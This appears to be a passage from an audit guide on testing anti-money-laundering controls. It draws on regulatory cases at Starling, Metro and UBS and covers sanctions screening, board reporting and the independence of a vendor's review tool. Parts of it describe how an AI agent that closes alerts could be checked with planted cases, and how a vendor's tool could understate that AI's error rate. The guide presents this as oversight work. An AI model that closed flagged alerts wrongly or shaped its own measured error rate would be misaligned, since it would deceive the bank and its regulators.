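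Reviewing alerts would not have exposed the fault at Starling, and between July 2022 and January 2023 the system produced no sanctions alerts on individual customers to review. Starling might have noticed the problem if it had tracked the number of alerts, but it kept no such figures. Counting customer records wouldn't have helped either, because the system could have received every record and still been missing most of the sanctions list. Completeness checks therefore need to include the lists and rules that the software uses. After Starling corrected the settings, it screened its 3.5 million active customers again and got about 48,000 alerts.

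To test an AI agent that closes alerts, the auditor can set up a fictitious company whose payments copy the restaurant owner's €48,000 transfer. The monitoring system should raise an alert, and the agent should escalate it. If the agent closes the alert, the closure should at least appear on the list the bank samples from. Someone in compliance needs to know about the test so nobody files a real SAR on an invented customer.

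The same method works for document classification. The auditor can submit a blurred phone photo of a test court order and check whether it reaches the lawyers, and how quickly.

### Following findings to a change

The auditor can take 20 confirmed wrong closures from at least six months ago and trace what happened to each. The bank should have reopened each case, decided whether to file a SAR, found the cause and searched for similar closures. If the bank changed the software, the auditor should look for the same error in recent samples.

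This test misses problems that staff noticed but nobody recorded as findings. At Metro, staff tried to warn senior colleagues about the rejected records in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018 a steering group agreed to review the problem, but someone removed that decision from the final minutes, intending to return to it when the bank understood the problem better. The group did not discuss it again until April 2019, according to the FCA. An auditor might have found this by comparing draft and final minutes, or by asking staff which problems they had reported without result.

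The reasons given for closing alerts can also reveal problems that nobody recorded as findings. UBS's investigators sometimes came across foreign-currency wires from types of account that their report wasn't supposed to cover. They closed the alerts as "generated in error" or "not in scope of the manual control", but UBS never checked whether it was properly monitoring such wires elsewhere, and it wasn't. An auditor should read a sample of closures with reasons like these and check which system, if any, covers the activity.

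The FCA warned Starling in a March 2021 letter that the bank screened customers only against sanctioned individuals with known links to the UK. Starling corrected the fault almost two years later, after its own review. Following up that letter would have exposed the fault in 2021 without any new testing.

Before closing a finding, an auditor should rerun the test that exposed the original fault and get a clean result, because a new system may not correct the fault. UBS paid a $14.5 million penalty in 2018, partly for inadequate monitoring of foreign-currency wires, and told FinCEN that it expected to have a new system by mid-2019. It launched the system in 2021 with the faults described above, and FINRA discovered in a routine examination that UBS had not corrected the problem.

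Look-backs need auditing too. Metro's first look-back produced 10,162 alerts. The bank's own audit then found that a coding error had left out customers. Correcting the error added 4,946 alerts, about a third of the eventual total, and led to 29 SARs on top of the 124 from the first round. Metro began that audit in late 2020, but staff did not review the additional alerts until early 2022.

### Comparing the board's papers with the results

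A reported error rate can change as it passes through layers of management, so the auditor should trace it from the reviewers' original answers to the paper the directors read.

In the invented bank's month, reviewers found 17 wrong closures among 1,400. A manager could truthfully tell the board that 98.8 per cent of the reviewed closures were correct. But that figure is unweighted, so it doesn't describe the 80,000 closures. If the bank's limit is 1 per cent, a more useful report would be:

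"We estimate that the software wrongly closed 380 of 80,000 alerts. The true number could plausibly be between about 220 and 900. Our limit is 800, so we have not yet shown that we are within it."

The board also needs each stratum's results and limit, the number of records that don't match the source systems, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and the number of overdue corrections. The auditor can ask a director what error rate would make the board restrict the software. If the director doesn't know, the board is probably not using the figures.

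In September 2021 Starling accepted a restriction that barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers, and it then opened 54,359 such accounts. Its directors would have struggled to judge whether this control, one of the bank's most important, was working. A consultancy found that different committees had received different information, some of which covered how to reduce or remove the restriction rather than whether the bank was applying it properly. Internal audit did not know about the restriction until late 2022. Comparing the committees' papers would have exposed the inconsistency, but an auditor would have had to check a sample of new accounts against the restriction to find the forbidden ones.

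### When one vendor supplies the AI and the review tool

Some vendors may offer a bank both the AI that closes alerts and the tool people use to review those closures. None of the cases above tests whether such a review can stay independent, so that has to be judged from how the tool works.

The vendor benefits from a low error rate and can produce one without cheating. Its tool might omit alerts on which the AI crashed, show reviewers the AI's reasons before they decide, or leave unresolved cases out of the calculation. Each is a defensible default, but all tend to lower the measured error rate.

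Shared data is a harder problem, because if a tool shows reviewers only the data the AI received, they can't see what data was missing. UBS's monthly reports failed for a similar reason, although no outside vendor was at fault. A second AI from the same vendor may also miss the same things as the first.

The review can still be independent if the bank controls the parts that determine the result:

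- The bank takes the list of decisions from its own systems and draws the sample with its own program.
- Reviewers can open the ledger and customer files directly, and lock their answers before seeing the AI's.
- The bank can export every answer and calculate the error rate itself.
- The vendor cannot edit the decision log, identify planted cases or train its AI on the reviews that the bank uses to measure it.

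These safeguards reduce the vendor's tool to little more than a form. If the bank lacks its own list or direct access to the source records, it should treat the result as the vendor's assessment of its own product.

A separate review tool costs more and needs another data feed, which could also fail, so a bank may reasonably object to adding one. The bank can test whether the vendor's tool makes reviewers miss wrong closures. Suppose it has collected 100 wrong closures from past reviews. It randomly assigns 50 to reviewers who use the tool and 50 to equally experienced reviewers who work from the source systems, and mixes correct closures into both sets. If the reviewers using the tool catch 30 wrong closures and the others catch 42, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank should stop relying on the tool until it knows what the reviewers could not see.
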